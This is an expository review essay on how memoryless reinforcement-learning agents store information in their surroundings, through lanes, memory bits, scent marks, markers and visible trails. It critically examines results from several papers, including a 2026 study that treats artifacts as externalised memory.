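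Removing the need for storage is the only test that separates trained storage from accidental use. The experimenter adds the second light at the junction and retrains the agent. Without retraining, the agent's weights are fixed and it sees the same thing at the entrance as before, so it will choose the same lane. The experimenter also needs several runs, because training with the second light in place neither encourages nor discourages writing. Two of the four deterministic lane rules depend on the colour, so half the agents might still write by chance.

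A small penalty for changing lanes solves this problem. Suppose the agent starts in the lower lane, loses *k* when it changes lanes, and earns 1 for a correct turn. In the original maze, an agent that changes lanes only on red averages 1 − *k*/2, while one that never changes averages ½, so writing increases the average reward if *k* is less than 1. With the second light, an agent that never changes lanes earns the full 1, so any positive penalty makes training discourage writing. In the coin maze, the agent keeps changing lanes as long as the coin is worth more than *k*.

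### Paired tasks in POPGym Arcade

Testing an agent with the need for memory removed requires two versions of a task that differ only in what the agent can see. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) provide such pairs, which they call twins, in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*. Their benchmark has ten basic tasks, including Minesweeper, Tetris and the bat-and-ball game Breakout, and 120 versions in all. Both twins have the same dynamics, but one shows the full state and the other hides part of it. In the partially observable Breakout, for example, the ball disappears. An experimenter can switch from one twin to the other mid-episode.

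Wang and colleagues built the twins to study internal memory. To study external storage, an experimenter could train many memoryless agents on each twin and compare how often their actions leave usable traces. If agents leave more of them in the partially observable twin, that would suggest they learned to store information there, provided that they can leave traces in that twin and see them later. If a memoryless agent does well on a task whose rewards depend on the distant past, its observations must contain a record or a leak. The experimenter can look for it by altering the cue and the suspected record.

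Comparing agents with and without internal memory only when part of the state is hidden can mislead. Wang and colleagues trained seven kinds of memory network and found that, on average, every kind did worse than a memory-free network even when the full state was visible. Two of them, GDN and MinGRU, scored almost the same on the partially observable tasks, 0.469 and 0.471 on a scale from 0 to 1. But GDN lost 0.090 less than MinGRU when part of the state was hidden, and it fell 0.091 further below the memory-free network on the fully visible tasks. A memoryless agent could therefore match one with internal memory because the memory network is hard to train, without storing anything in its surroundings.

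In the fully observable versions of the tasks, the current screen contains everything an agent needs, but the networks' estimates of future reward still depended on screens from the first two-thirds of the episode. Internal records can therefore keep influencing an agent that doesn't need them. If external records do the same, a memoryless agent's turn might still depend on its lane after the second light has made the lane irrelevant, so the experimenter has to check separately whether the agent has stopped writing the record and whether it has stopped reading it.

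## Agents that are given marks or memory bits to write

An agent can use its lane in a two-lane corridor as a record only because the corridor happens to be wide enough. Designers can rely less on chance by giving the agent something to write on, such as a memory bit or a marker that it can drop. The designer then decides how long a mark lasts and ensures that the agent can observe it. The agent still has to learn what to write and how to act when it reads the mark later, which has often proved difficult.

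### One bit for a loading cart

In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling gave the agent memory bits that it can observe, and actions that set or clear them. The policy stays memoryless because it still chooses each action from the current observation, which now includes the bits. They compared this to tying a string around a finger as a reminder.

The main example is a cart that drives from an unloading place to a loading place and back. The cart can't see whether it is carrying a load, and the stretch in between looks the same in both directions. One memory bit is enough to solve this. The cart sets the bit at the unloading place and clears it at the loading place. In between, it drives right if the bit is set and left if it is clear.

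The bit would work equally well as a switch on the wall or a register in the cart's controller, though only the switch is outside the agent. A machine with a memoryless policy may therefore still have a memory, or it may not.

An agent can write to its memory bits with a separate action, which takes a time step, or each ordinary action can also set every bit. Combining the two saves time but doubles the number of actions for each bit, so an agent with four movements and six bits has 4 × 2⁶ = 256 actions. Peshkin and colleagues used separate actions.

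With enough bits, the best memoryless policy is as good as the best policy that uses the entire history. Toro Icarte and colleagues proved this with belief states, which contain everything in the history that matters for choosing an action. Four things determine the agent's new belief state: its previous belief state, its previous observation, its previous action and its current observation. The agent can see the current observation, so the memory has to hold only the other three. It can do so with *k* bits if

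*k* ≥ ⌈log₂ |*O*|⌉ + ⌈log₂ |*A*|⌉ + ⌈log₂ *u*⌉

where |*O*| is the number of possible observations, |*A*| is the number of actions, *u* is the largest number of different belief states that can go with any one observation, and the brackets mean rounding up. For 30 observations, 4 actions and 10 belief states, this gives 5 + 2 + 4 = 11 bits. Many tasks need far fewer, as the cart does. In other tasks the belief state may never repeat, which makes *u* infinite, and the formula then gives no finite number.

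Peshkin and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on five small problems. One problem needed no memory, and in the other four the agent had a single bit. SARSA(1) waits until the end of a trial and then adjusts the value of every choice the agent made towards the reward that followed it. VAPS(1), a version of a method by Baird and Moore, gives the most credit or blame to unusual choices. For an observation *x* and an action *u*, the adjustment is proportional to

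*N*(*x*, *u*) − *N*(*x*) × Pr(*u* | *x*)

which is the number of times the agent took the action minus the number of times its policy would lead one to expect. If the agent sees *x* once and takes an action that it normally chooses 10% of the time, the difference is 0.9. For an action that it normally chooses 90% of the time, it is only 0.1.

Both algorithms easily found optimal policies for three of the problems, including a maze and a cart with three locations. When the cart had five locations, most of the 50 runs settled on the optimal trial length of 9 steps, which would be four moves each way and one step to change the bit. A few runs reached 9 steps and then got worse.

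The algorithms differed only on the fifth problem, in which the cart could also pick up the wrong load and receive a penalty. VAPS(1) consistently came close to the best policy and SARSA(1) did not. When a cart with a good policy took the wrong load while exploring, SARSA(1) penalised every choice on that trip equally, including the correct uses of the bit, while VAPS(1) assigned most of the penalty to the one unusual choice.

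### Why writing is hard to learn

If the agent in the one-cell-wide T-maze has a memory bit, its success rate is ½ + ½*wr*, as in the two-lane maze. Here *w* measures how strongly the bit depends on the colour, and *r* measures how strongly the turn depends on the bit. Neither writing nor reading helps without the other. If both *w* and *r* are zero, a small change to either alone doesn't affect the success rate, so training has nothing to reinforce. Even if chance has raised both to 0.1, the success rate is only 50.5%, and it would take about 40,000 episodes for that advantage over a coin toss to reach two standard errors.

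The agent also has to preserve the record. In the version Toro Icarte and colleagues studied, the agent writes a value at every step, so it can keep a bit only by writing the same value again. If it copies the bit correctly 95% of the time, its advantage over guessing the bit is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, just as it would be if the agent had a 5% chance of slipping between lanes. After ten steps, about a third of the advantage remains. An untrained agent that writes at random loses the whole advantage in one step.

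There is a further problem with learning methods that update their estimates one step at a time. Such a method estimates the value of an action as

*R* + γ × value of the next observation

where *R* is the immediate reward. This is correct if the next observation is a full state, but partial observability means that it is not. Eberhard's article for AIhub gives the assumption of an MDP as the reason why Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, fails on the T-maze. Adding a memory doesn't make the assumption true, because the same memory contents can follow different histories.

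Toro Icarte and colleagues constructed a task that isolates this error. The agent's observation never changes, and it earns a reward of 1 only if it takes actions 1, 2 and 3 in that order. Its memory can hold one action. The best policy takes and saves action 1, takes and saves action 2 when the memory contains action 1, and takes action 3 when the memory contains action 2.

Suppose an agent with this policy tries starting with action 2. Its memory then contains 2, which in the past was followed by a reward of 1 on the next step. A one-step update therefore gives the wrong start a value of γ. The correct start gets only γ², because its reward comes one step later. With γ = 0.9, the values are 0.9 and 0.81, so the agent switches to the wrong start and earns nothing. In the experiment, Q-learning kept jumping between the optimal policy and one that earned no reward.

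### Eligibility traces

Loch and Singh (1998), in *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy*, argued that researchers had given up on ordinary learning methods too early. The theoretical results against these methods covered only algorithms without *eligibility traces*, and they concerned the worst case. An eligibility trace is a number attached to each pair of an observation and an action. It goes to 1 when the agent takes that action after that observation, and at every later step the algorithm multiplies it by γλ, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. The algorithm Sarsa(λ) then updates every pair at once:

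value(*x*, *a*) ← value(*x*, *a*) + α × δ × trace(*x*, *a*)

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the latest surprise, the difference between the one-step estimate above and the current value of the action just taken. If γ is close to 1 and λ is 0.9, an action taken ten steps earlier gets 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the full adjustment. With λ = 0.5 it gets about 0.1%, and with λ = 0 it gets nothing. The traces are a short-term memory in the training algorithm, and the trained policy does not use them.

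This helps because two states that produce the same observation may lead to different places on the next step, which gives the algorithm conflicting evidence about an action. A few steps later, the agent may reach a place that makes it clear whether the action was good.

Loch and Singh used Sarsa(0.9) on four tasks from earlier research:

| Task | Memoryless policy from Sarsa(0.9) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
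| Grid with 46 starting cells | 416 steps in total from all starts | 404 steps for an agent that sees the full state |
| Office with 89 states | Reached the goal in 77% of trials | 58.6% for the best earlier method |
| Grid with 11 states | Reward of 0.024 per step | 0.12 for a policy that uses belief states |
| Shuttle between two space stations | Reward of 1.02 per step | 1.81 for the best policy with memory |

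In the first grid, the result matched the best deterministic memoryless policy out of about 10¹⁸, which Littman had found earlier through a computationally intensive search. The office result is more mixed than the percentages alone show, because Sarsa(0.9) took a median of 73 steps to reach the goal and the earlier method took 51. In the last two tasks, a check of every deterministic memoryless policy confirmed that Sarsa(0.9) had found the best one, but even that policy performed poorly. Scores rose to 0.112 in the 11-state grid when the agent also used one previous observation, and to 1.80 in the shuttle task when it used two.

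A follow-up, *Effect of Eligibility Traces on Finding Optimal Memoryless Policies*, interprets these results as a sign that traces are necessary for finding the best memoryless policy. Traces are at least very useful, but the scores can't be used to tell whether any of the agents stored information externally. An agent can do well without a record if the hidden part of the state seldom matters. The shuttle task also has a built-in record of the station visited most recently, which the agent can see. The agent writes this record by docking at a station, but the designer chose its content and meaning.

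### Memories that cannot hold a false record

Binary memories had a poor reputation when Toro Icarte and colleagues revisited them in 2020. Peshkin's approach had worked on small problems that needed one bit but had not scaled to larger ones. In the cookie task, where pressing a button switches off a downward force, one bit is enough to record whether the force is on, but neither Q-learning nor a method that looked five steps ahead learned to use the bit reliably.

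One reason is that the agent can record events that haven't happened. If it writes the value that means "force off" without pressing the button, it next observes a situation that has usually led to a quick reward, so a one-step update reinforces the false entry. An agent that uses its position as a record can't do this as easily, because it has to travel to the position that stands for the false event.

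Toro Icarte and colleagues restricted what the agent could write. In their Ok memory, which holds *k* items, the agent decides at each step whether to save its current observation, and a new item replaces the oldest. Their OAk memory saves the current action as well. The agent can't save an event that never occurred, though it may fail to save something important. The restriction also keeps the number of actions small. With four movements, the agent has 8 combined actions if it uses a six-item Ok memory, compared with 256 if it can write six bits freely.

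In the cookie task, the one-item Ok memory performed better than either a single bit or a memory that automatically kept the previous observation. Sarsa(λ) learned to use the Ok memory with λ at 0, 0.5 or 1. With the single bit, it succeeded only at λ = 1, and its performance was unstable. Eligibility traces therefore matter most when the agent can freely choose what to write, and a more restrictive memory can partly replace them.

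The researchers then compared the memories on larger tasks using PPO, a widely used method that improves a policy in small steps. They ran each combination 30 times:

- *Hallway tasks.* The agent had to fetch things from rooms that it could see only from inside. It solved these tasks with six-item Ok and OAk memories. With an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, it did no better than chance.
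- *Small grid tasks designed to test memory.* Three-item Ok and OAk memories led to good policies in every run, while about half the LSTM runs ended in poor ones.
- *Atari games.* An agent that saw one frame at a time did about as well at Pong with a three-item Ok memory as with the last three frames, and better at Seaquest than with an LSTM.

An LSTM can store the few facts that the hallway tasks require, so its failure there was a failure of training. On ordinary processors, training with Ok memories was 1.06 to 9.85 times as fast as training an LSTM, and on graphics processors it was 1.71 to 2.94 times as fast. But training with binary memories was about as fast as with Ok memories, so the speedup came from leaving out the recurrent network. OAk memories were slower than the LSTM on the Atari games.

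Restricting the memory can also rule out the best policy. In the task that requires three actions in order, every observation is the same, so a one-item Ok memory can only be empty or full, and the agent cannot tell the three steps apart. An Ok memory would need room for two items, but a one-item OAk memory is enough because it saves which action the agent took.

A bigger binary memory does not guarantee success. Toro Icarte and colleagues proved this with a two-step task in which the agent always sees the same observation and chooses among actions 0, 1, 2 and 3. Taking action 0 and then action 2 earns a reward of 1, the highest possible. Taking action 1 and then action 3 earns 0.75. Taking action 2 second loses 0.5 if the first action was 1, and loses 5 if the first action was 2 or 3.

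At first the agent acts and writes at random, so its memory contains no information about its first action. Action 2 then looks bad as a second action, with an average reward of (1 − 0.5 − 5 − 5)/4, or about −2.4, while action 3 averages about 0.56. Starting with 0 also looks bad, because the agent doesn't yet follow it with 2. A method that gradually shifts the policy towards whatever currently looks best therefore settles on 1 followed by 3. Given a particular rule for breaking ties, this happens for any number of bits, even if the method has the exact value of every action under its current policy. In an experiment, an agent with five bits stopped at a reward of 0.75, while an agent with a one-item OAk memory found the policy that earns 1. A first action of 0 saved in the OAk memory correctly identifies the one situation in which action 2 is good.

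### Scent marks that lead home

In *Reactive Agents Learn to Add Epistemic Structures to the World*, Chandrasekharan and Stewart (2004) asked how an animal might come to leave marks that make its later decisions easier, as red foxes do when they urinate on food stores they have emptied. They simulated ten agents that travelled between a home and a food source on a 30-by-30 grid whose edges wrapped around.

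At each step an agent could move at random, move towards the most "home-like" or most "target-like" nearby cell, or stay where it was and make its own cell more like one or the other. Marking therefore slowed the agent down. The marks faded and spread to neighbouring cells, as a scent would, and agents could sense the strength of both kinds in their current cell. The agents were not strictly memoryless, because they also had two internal values, one for whether they had reached the food on this trip and one for how long ago they had last made a mark. The first value recorded whether they should be heading for the food or for home, and the marks could supply information about which nearby cell to move to.

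The researchers trained the agents in two ways. An evolutionary algorithm tried tables of rules, with one action for each of the 192 situations an agent could distinguish. The average rose from 0.07 to 1.9 round trips per 100 steps after a few hundred generations. In the other experiment, each agent used Q-learning during a single run of 1,000 steps. It received a reward of −1 for every step and 0 when it completed a trip. By the end of the run, a trip took about 150 steps, compared with about 300 for agents that couldn't make marks.

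The agents that could make marks spent 58% of their time doing so, or about 87 of the 150 steps, so they covered the route with about 63 steps of movement instead of 300. The improvement largely disappeared when the researchers allowed only one kind of mark or removed any of the agents' sensors, so the agents needed to both write and read the marks. However, all ten agents shared the grid, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of an agent's own marks from the benefit of the others' marks.

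The designers had chosen what each mark meant, since the action "move towards what is home-like" worked on both the real home and home-like marks. The agents learned when to make each kind of mark and when to follow it. *Externalizing Internal State* goes further and proposes moving some of a robot's internal states into markers placed in its environment, so that the robot finds current information there and has less to keep up to date internally.

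In *The Origin of Epistemic Structures and Proto-representations*, Chandrasekharan and Stewart later tried to replace one of the built-in values. They let the agents move directly towards home or food but no longer told them which to look for. Instead, each agent had a single value that it could set to 0 or 1. Every variation failed. They concluded that this kind of memory was too fragile because one wrong entry made it useless. They succeeded only with a memory that changed gradually and stored a separate value for each situation, as scent marks do for each place.

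The task that Chandrasekharan and Stewart's agents failed is almost the same as the loading-cart task, which Peshkin's algorithms had solved with one bit. The most obvious difference is that Peshkin's algorithms judged each choice by the outcome of the whole trial, while Chandrasekharan and Stewart used Q-learning. Toro Icarte's results with Sarsa(λ) and a single bit follow the same pattern. The unreliability of one-bit memory may therefore be due as much to the learning method as to the bit.

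### Markers for a ball that is out of sight

Chung and Choe (2011), in *Emergence of Memory in Reactive Agents Equipped With Environmental Markers*, evolved feedforward networks, which have no internal memory, to control agents that could drop and detect markers. The agents had to catch falling balls in one task and gather food in another. Both tasks required memory, and the feedforward networks performed adequately compared with recurrent ones.

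Choe and other colleagues later asked which kind of memory evolves most easily. In *Use of External Markers by Reactive Agents as an Easier Evolutionary Route*, by Mahato, Kaliyur and colleagues, an agent moves left and right along the ground while two balls fall, one on each side. One lands after 250 steps and the other after 750. The agent can see both at first, but by the time it catches the fast ball, the slow one is out of sensor range.

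The agent's position at that moment records which ball was slow. An agent on the left has just caught the left ball, so it should go right. But it can't observe its position. With nothing in view, its sensors give the same reading on both sides, and a feedforward network always responds to the same reading in the same way. That response takes the agent towards the slow ball from one side and away from it from the other. A marker supplies the missing information, because two extra sensors can detect where it lies.

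Mahato and colleagues compared feedforward networks that could drop markers with two kinds of network that had internal memory. Time-delay networks received copies of earlier sensor readings from up to 240 steps back, and recurrent networks could develop internal loops. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT changed both the connections and their strengths. Each run had a population of 200 networks and up to 100 generations, and it succeeded if some network caught all four balls in two trials, one with the fast ball on each side. There were 150 runs for each type:

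| Type of network | Runs that succeeded | Average generation of success |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward with markers | 100% | 11 |
| Time-delay, 5 sets of earlier readings | 61% | 48 |
| Time-delay, 10 sets | 75% | 50 |
| Time-delay, 15 sets | 73% | 53 |
| Time-delay, 20 sets | 77% | 47 |
| Recurrent | 36% | 59 |

The averages include only successful runs. The agents with markers also did best when the researchers changed the speed of the balls without evolving the agents further. They kept their success rate when the balls fell more slowly and at some higher speeds.

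The size of the gap depends partly on how the runs began. Networks with markers started with connections from the marker sensors to the outputs, and from the ball sensors to the output that dropped a marker. They could therefore read and write markers from the first generation, and evolution only had to find suitable connection strengths. Time-delay networks began with their delayed inputs disconnected, and recurrent networks began with no loops, so both had to acquire new connections first. Mahato and colleagues regard this difference as the point of the comparison, since an animal that already excretes and has a sense of smell needs no new wiring to use marks. The result concerns how easily evolution finds each solution from those starting points. It doesn't establish that markers are easier to learn for a recurrent network that already has its loops and is trained by other methods.

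The designers specified how markers worked, but the agents' ways of using them evolved. In one of the two trials, some agents began dropping markers at once and stopped when they had caught the fast ball. In the other trial, the same agents dropped a few while chasing the fast ball and left a long trail after catching the slow one. A second group followed a sparser version of the first pattern, and others used markers less regularly. All the successful agents nevertheless moved in very similar ways, so their movements alone would not reveal how they used markers. Some of the marking may have served no purpose, since a trail left after catching the slow ball comes too late to help catch it.

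In preliminary runs, Mahato and colleagues allowed networks to evolve both markers and internal loops. The successful networks relied heavily on markers and had at most one loop. This suggests that agents capable of internal memory can still store information outside themselves when external storage is easier to evolve.

Mahato and colleagues expect markers to work best when the information concerns a place, as it does here. A single type of marker would be less suitable for remembering a sequence, and agents that shared a space would have to tell their own markers from those of others. An agent must also learn when to drop a marker before the marker is useful. It doesn't have to learn this if moving automatically leaves a visible trail, and *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* reports that agents that saw such trails needed less memory to learn a good policy.

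## Navigation agents that can see their own paths

In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (April 2026), John Martin, Fraser Mince, Esra'a Saleh and Amy Pajak studied how visible paths and trails affect agents that have to find a goal on a grid. With a path in view, an agent could often earn as much reward as one with more adjustable weights and no path. The researchers interpret the saved weights as memory that the environment supplies. The saving is clear in several experiments, but most of it comes from pictures that contain no information about what the agent did earlier.

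Martin presented the work in May at UMass Amherst's *Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium* (2026). In his CV, Martin (2026) lists the paper as under review at the Reinforcement Learning Conference. The conference's preliminary proceedings, RLJ (2026), include another paper he co-wrote but not this one, so it may not have passed peer review.

### What an artifact guarantees

An observation *o* is an *artifact* of a different observation *o*′ if the agent never sees *o* without having seen *o*′ earlier. A page with a folded corner is an example. A reader who comes across one in their own book knows that they saw the page before, with its corner flat, provided that nobody else folds pages in that book. In symbols, the condition is

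Pr(*O*ₜ′ = *o*′ | *O*ₜ = *o*) = 1, for some earlier step *t*′

where *O*ₜ is the observation at step *t*. An environment that contains at least one artifact is *artifactual*.

The formula is slightly stricter than the verbal definition because it also specifies when the earlier observation occurred. The reader with the folded page knows they saw it flat earlier but may not know on which day.

If the guarantee has to hold whatever the agent does, the two-lane T-maze, the clearest example of external storage so far, doesn't qualify. An agent can take the upper lane after seeing green, so being in the upper lane doesn't guarantee that the light was red. The guarantee holds only once the agent's policy is to always take the upper lane on red and the lower lane on green. An account of what agents store in their surroundings therefore has to include the policy as well as the environment.

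### The Artifact Reduction Theorem

The paper's main theorem concerns a history *H*, a list of the agent's recent observations and actions. Suppose that *H* contains *m* observations, including both *o*′ and its artifact *o*. Deleting *o*′ leaves a shorter history *H*′ with *m* − 1 observations, and the theorem states that the shorter one is just as useful for predicting the next observation:

I(next observation; *H*) = I(next observation; *H*′)

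Here I is mutual information, as in the experiments of Klyubin and colleagues.

The proof takes two steps. First, the information in the full history equals the information in the shorter history plus whatever the deleted observation adds for someone who already has the rest:

I(next; *H*) = I(next; *H*′) + I(next; deleted observation | *H*′)

Second, that person can work out the deleted observation, because *H*′ still contains *o*, and *o* guarantees *o*′. Learning it would tell them nothing new, so the last term is zero.

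In the two-lane maze with the colour-following policy, this means a record of the episode can leave out the colour as long as it includes the lane. The theorem does not show that an agent can do without a record altogether. A memoryless agent has only its current observation, so it can act as well as an agent with a full record only if that observation already provides all the relevant information in the rest of the record.

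A corollary in the paper's supplement extends the result to several artifacts. If a history of *m* observations contains *k* artifacts, *m* − *k* observations are supposed to be enough. This is false when two artifacts guarantee the same earlier observation. Suppose an agent always passes through the same doorway on its first step, then sees red or green, then sees a circle or a square, with all four combinations equally likely. A gate then opens for a red circle or a green square and stays shut otherwise. The colour and the shape are both artifacts of the doorway, so the corollary implies that one of the three observations is enough to predict the gate. But the prediction requires both the colour and the shape, because neither alone gives any information about whether the gate will open. The two artifacts save only one observation because they both make the same one, the doorway, redundant.

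### Memory as a saving in capacity

The theorem concerns the length of a history, while the experiments measure *capacity*, which the researchers define as the amount of storage an agent has, such as the number of weights in its network. Martin states this definition in the slides: "When we say memory, we mean capacity."

Their definition of externalised memory compares two agents of the same design that differ only in capacity. One has capacity *C* and achieves performance *P* in an artifactual environment. The other has capacity *C*′ and achieves *P*′ in an *artifactless copy*, which has the same layout and rewards but enough randomness that no observation guarantees an earlier one. The first agent externalises memory if

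*C* < *C*′ and *P* ≥ *P*′

so it does at least as well with less. The argument for calling this memory has two premises. Achieving a goal takes a fixed amount of capacity, and capacity can come only from the agent or the environment. If an agent achieves the same goal with less capacity of its own, the environment must have provided the rest.

This condition is too easy to meet when extra capacity no longer helps. If 100 weights are enough to solve a task perfectly, an agent with 100 weights matches one with 200, even if the artifacts have no effect. The slides for *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* give what Martin calls "a better definition", which also requires every agent with capacity *C* or less to do worse than *P* in the artifactless copy. This rules out the example, because an agent with 100 weights would do just as well in the copy.

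### Paths and landmarks on a grid

The agents moved on a 13-by-13 grid. Each cell had its own random 8-by-8 pattern of pixels, about 10% of them black. An agent saw its own cell and the eight around it as a 24-by-24-pixel picture. It could not see its coordinates or the goal, and it could detect a wall only by trying to move and staying in place. It earned a reward of 1 only when it reached the goal, so its total reward is the number of times it did so.

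All the agents chose actions from the current picture alone. The simpler ones used linear Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action as a weighted sum of numbers taken from the picture, with 16 to 576 weights per action. The others were DQNs, which estimate these values with a neural network, here with two or three layers of 4 to 32 units. For each agent, the researchers chose the learning rate that gave the most reward, then reported the average of 30 new runs with different random seeds. They counted a result as externalised memory if a smaller agent that could see its path earned significantly more reward than a larger agent that could not, using a one-sided test at the 0.05 level.

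Besides the shortest path from start to goal, they drew a path eight steps longer, a misleading path that headed towards the goal and then veered off, and a path from a random walk. In another version there were no paths, only landmarks such as circles, triangles and doughnuts that covered several cells. The average total rewards of the linear agents were:

| What the agent could see | 16 weights | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
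|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random patterns only | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Path eight steps longer | 553 | 2,655 | 8,896 | 8,874 | 9,258 |
| Misleading path | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
| The agent's own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

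An agent with 16 weights that could see the shortest path reached the goal more than three times as often as one with 64 weights that could not. If each run lasted 200,000 steps, the length given in Martin's slides, the smaller agent took about 31 steps per trip and the larger one about 104.

The researchers conclude that the path replaced at most 48 weights per action, the difference between 64 and 16. This number depends heavily on which agents they compared. The agent with 16 weights and a path also averaged slightly more than the agent with 400 weights and no path, 6,467 against 6,434. That gap is far too small to be significant, but the definition requires only that *P* be at least as high as *P*′, so on these averages the path would save 384 weights. Both figures are numbers of weights, not amounts of information in bits.

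The DQNs benefited less. A DQN with three layers of 16 units averaged 4,313 with the shortest path and 3,658 without it. A DQN with 32 units per layer and no path averaged 4,179, slightly less than the smaller network with the path, but the difference is smaller than its standard error.

### Following a path and telling cells apart

The researchers attribute the smallest agent's success to the simplicity of the policy it needs. The pictures from the 169 cells are all different, and a linear agent generally needs 169 weights to be able to assign any value to each cell independently. With 16 weights, it can't learn a separate response to each cell. But a visible path gives many cells something in common, so a few weights can encode a rule that works in all of them. For example, if the path only runs right or down, an agent can go right when there is path to its right and otherwise go down.

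The longer path also leads to the goal, but with 16 weights the agent that saw it earned only 553. A likely reason is that the paths have no direction marked on them. In an open grid, a path eight steps longer than necessary must include four steps away from the goal. On such a path, a rule such as "go right when there is path to the right" would sometimes send the agent back the way it came.

Larger agents benefited even from paths that could not have guided them to the goal. With 576 weights, the misleading path helped as much as the shortest one. With 64 weights, the random path helped more than the longer path, although only the longer path led to the goal. Landmarks raised average performance at every size. The researchers note that an agent that only followed paths would gain nothing from a random one. For linear agents, they count two cases of externalised memory with random paths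 and one with landmarks. For DQNs, they count one with random paths and two with landmarks.

These results rule out path-following as the whole explanation, but they also weaken the case for memory. Landmarks don't depend on anyone's behaviour, but like the paths, they are large, distinctive shapes that make it easier to tell one part of the grid from another. An agent that learns "go left near the triangle" can apply it in several cells instead of learning each random pattern separately. Faster learning of this kind would produce the higher totals at 256 weights and above, where the reward includes what the agent earned while still learning.

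A linear agent with 16 weights per action can base its estimates on only 16 numbers, while the largest has one for each of the 576 pixels. Reducing capacity therefore also reduces how much of the picture an agent can use, and a path may survive this loss of detail better than random dots do. Giving every agent the same inputs and varying only what it could compute from them would separate these effects.

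### A trail that the agent leaves itself

In the fading-trail experiment, the agent creates the path by moving. At each move, the environment marks up to eight pixels on the line from the old cell to the new one. It also selects 300 pixels from the whole grid at each step and clears marks from them with a probability of 25%. The grid has 104 × 104 = 10,816 pixels, so a mark survives each step with a probability of about 99.3%, and half of a stretch of trail that the agent doesn't revisit disappears in about 100 steps.

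The researchers tested only linear agents here, because the usual DQN failed to learn a good policy. A DQN trains on stored examples from earlier in the run, and these contain old trails that no longer match the grid.

All five averages were higher with the trail than without it, but only the agent with 256 weights met the researchers' criterion for externalised memory. It did so by beating the agent with 400 weights and no trail, which did unusually badly. That larger agent averaged 6,434, less than the 6,842 that the agent with 256 weights earned without a trail, although Martin's account of the definition assumes that performance rises steadily with capacity.

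Comparing agents of equal capacity avoids this problem. With 256 weights, the trail raised the average from 6,842 to 7,599, a gain of 757 with a standard error of about 534. A one-sided test of these figures gives a *p*-value of about 0.08, which misses the 0.05 level. The stricter definition also requires the agent with the trail to beat agents of its own size without one. At 400 weights the gain was 1,205, more than three standard errors, but that agent did not outperform the one with 576 weights and no trail. The researchers report weaker evidence of externalised memory at 400 weights, at the 0.11 level.

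Together, the five comparisons are fairly good evidence that the trail helps an agent earn more reward. The evidence that the trail replaces weights is much weaker, and in the slides Martin claims only that the definition is "approximately satisfied in a few cases".

Unlike the fixed paths, the trail contains information about the past, but seldom with the certainty that the definition of an artifact requires. A marked pixel can look like part of the random background, and an area without marks may have had marks that faded. But a faint line of marked pixels makes it likely that the agent has walked there.

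Much of that information concerns earlier trips. With 256 weights and the trail, the agent reached the goal about once every 26 steps over a 200,000-step run, so marks commonly last for several trips. According to the slides, the trail eventually settles on the cells the agent visits most often and resembles the shortest path. By then it mainly records the agent's habits, which are also in its weights. The agent in the two-lane maze instead stores what happened in the current episode, which its weights cannot contain.

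It is also unclear whether the trail helps because it records the agent's own movements. Even a random path increased the reward, so the agent may benefit from seeing more shapes. The researchers could test this by showing the agent a trail from another run, which would look similar but record different movements. If the agent did equally well, the record of its own movements would not explain the improvement.

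### More weights are not more memory

In the versions with fixed paths or landmarks, the agent doesn't need to remember anything within an episode. Every cell has its own picture, the goal stays in the same place, and the best action from a cell doesn't depend on how the agent got there. The current observation is therefore a full state in Singh and colleagues' sense, and some memoryless policy is optimal. A larger linear agent does better because it can represent or learn more of that policy.

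The one-cell-wide T-maze shows that the number of weights an agent has differs from the amount it remembers. A memoryless agent scores 50% there whether it has sixteen weights or a billion, and one remembered bit raises the score to 100%. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) uses "memory" in this second sense. It examines what an agent must store when two environments share an observational bottleneck but require incompatible actions, as the red and green episodes do at the junction.

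An agent can also save capacity without any information about the past. Suppose an agent sees two lamps and should go left if both are on or both are off, and right otherwise. No weighted sum of the two lamps can separate these cases, so a linear agent fails, but a network with more units succeeds. If we add a third lamp that is on exactly when the first two match, the linear agent can succeed using only that lamp. The agent needs less capacity because the environment has done part of the calculation, but the third lamp depends only on the current state of the other two.

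The capacity an agent needs to achieve a goal depends on how the environment presents the problem. A clearer presentation can reduce that capacity even when the environment stores no information, so this example undermines the premise that a goal requires a fixed amount.

Martin and his co-authors reply that reinforcement-learning researchers use the word "memory" for several different things, and that psychologists speak of *procedural memory*, the kind involved in habits and skills. An agent's weights change as it learns, so they represent its experience. On this view, artifacts are *episodic* memories, or knowledge of particular past events, that reduce the amount of procedural memory an agent needs. The terminology is defensible, and it makes the reduction in weights relevant to how agents learn. But a trained agent's weights stay fixed during an episode, so having fewer of them does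 not show that the agent has stored an event from that episode outside itself.

### Artifacts in the control condition

The grid without a path, which is the control condition, may already contain artifacts under the paper's definition. If the agent always starts from the same cell, it must see the starting picture before any other. Every other picture it sees is then an artifact of the starting one.

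The paper partly avoids this by requiring the earlier step's number to be nonzero, which excludes the starting observation if the count begins at zero. However, a cell that the agent must pass through to reach the goal causes the same problem. If the only route runs through a gap in a wall, any picture from beyond the wall guarantees that the agent saw the gap earlier.

The definition in Martin's slides requires only that the agent saw *o*′ at some earlier step, but adds a condition on all the steps between the two observations. Such a condition solves the problem only if it requires the agent to see *o*′ again before each new sighting of *o*. Having seen the starting picture once, hundreds of steps ago, is then not enough. A condition that only picked out the most recent sighting of *o*′ would change nothing, because anything the agent has seen has a most recent sighting.

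Fixed paths would be a problem even under a tighter definition. Each cell's unchanging picture works as a label for that cell. Seeing it guarantees that the agent visited some other cell earlier only if every route to the labeled cell goes through the other one. Drawing a path on the floor changes the labels but not the routes, so the grid's artifacts stay the same as long as every cell's picture remains unique.

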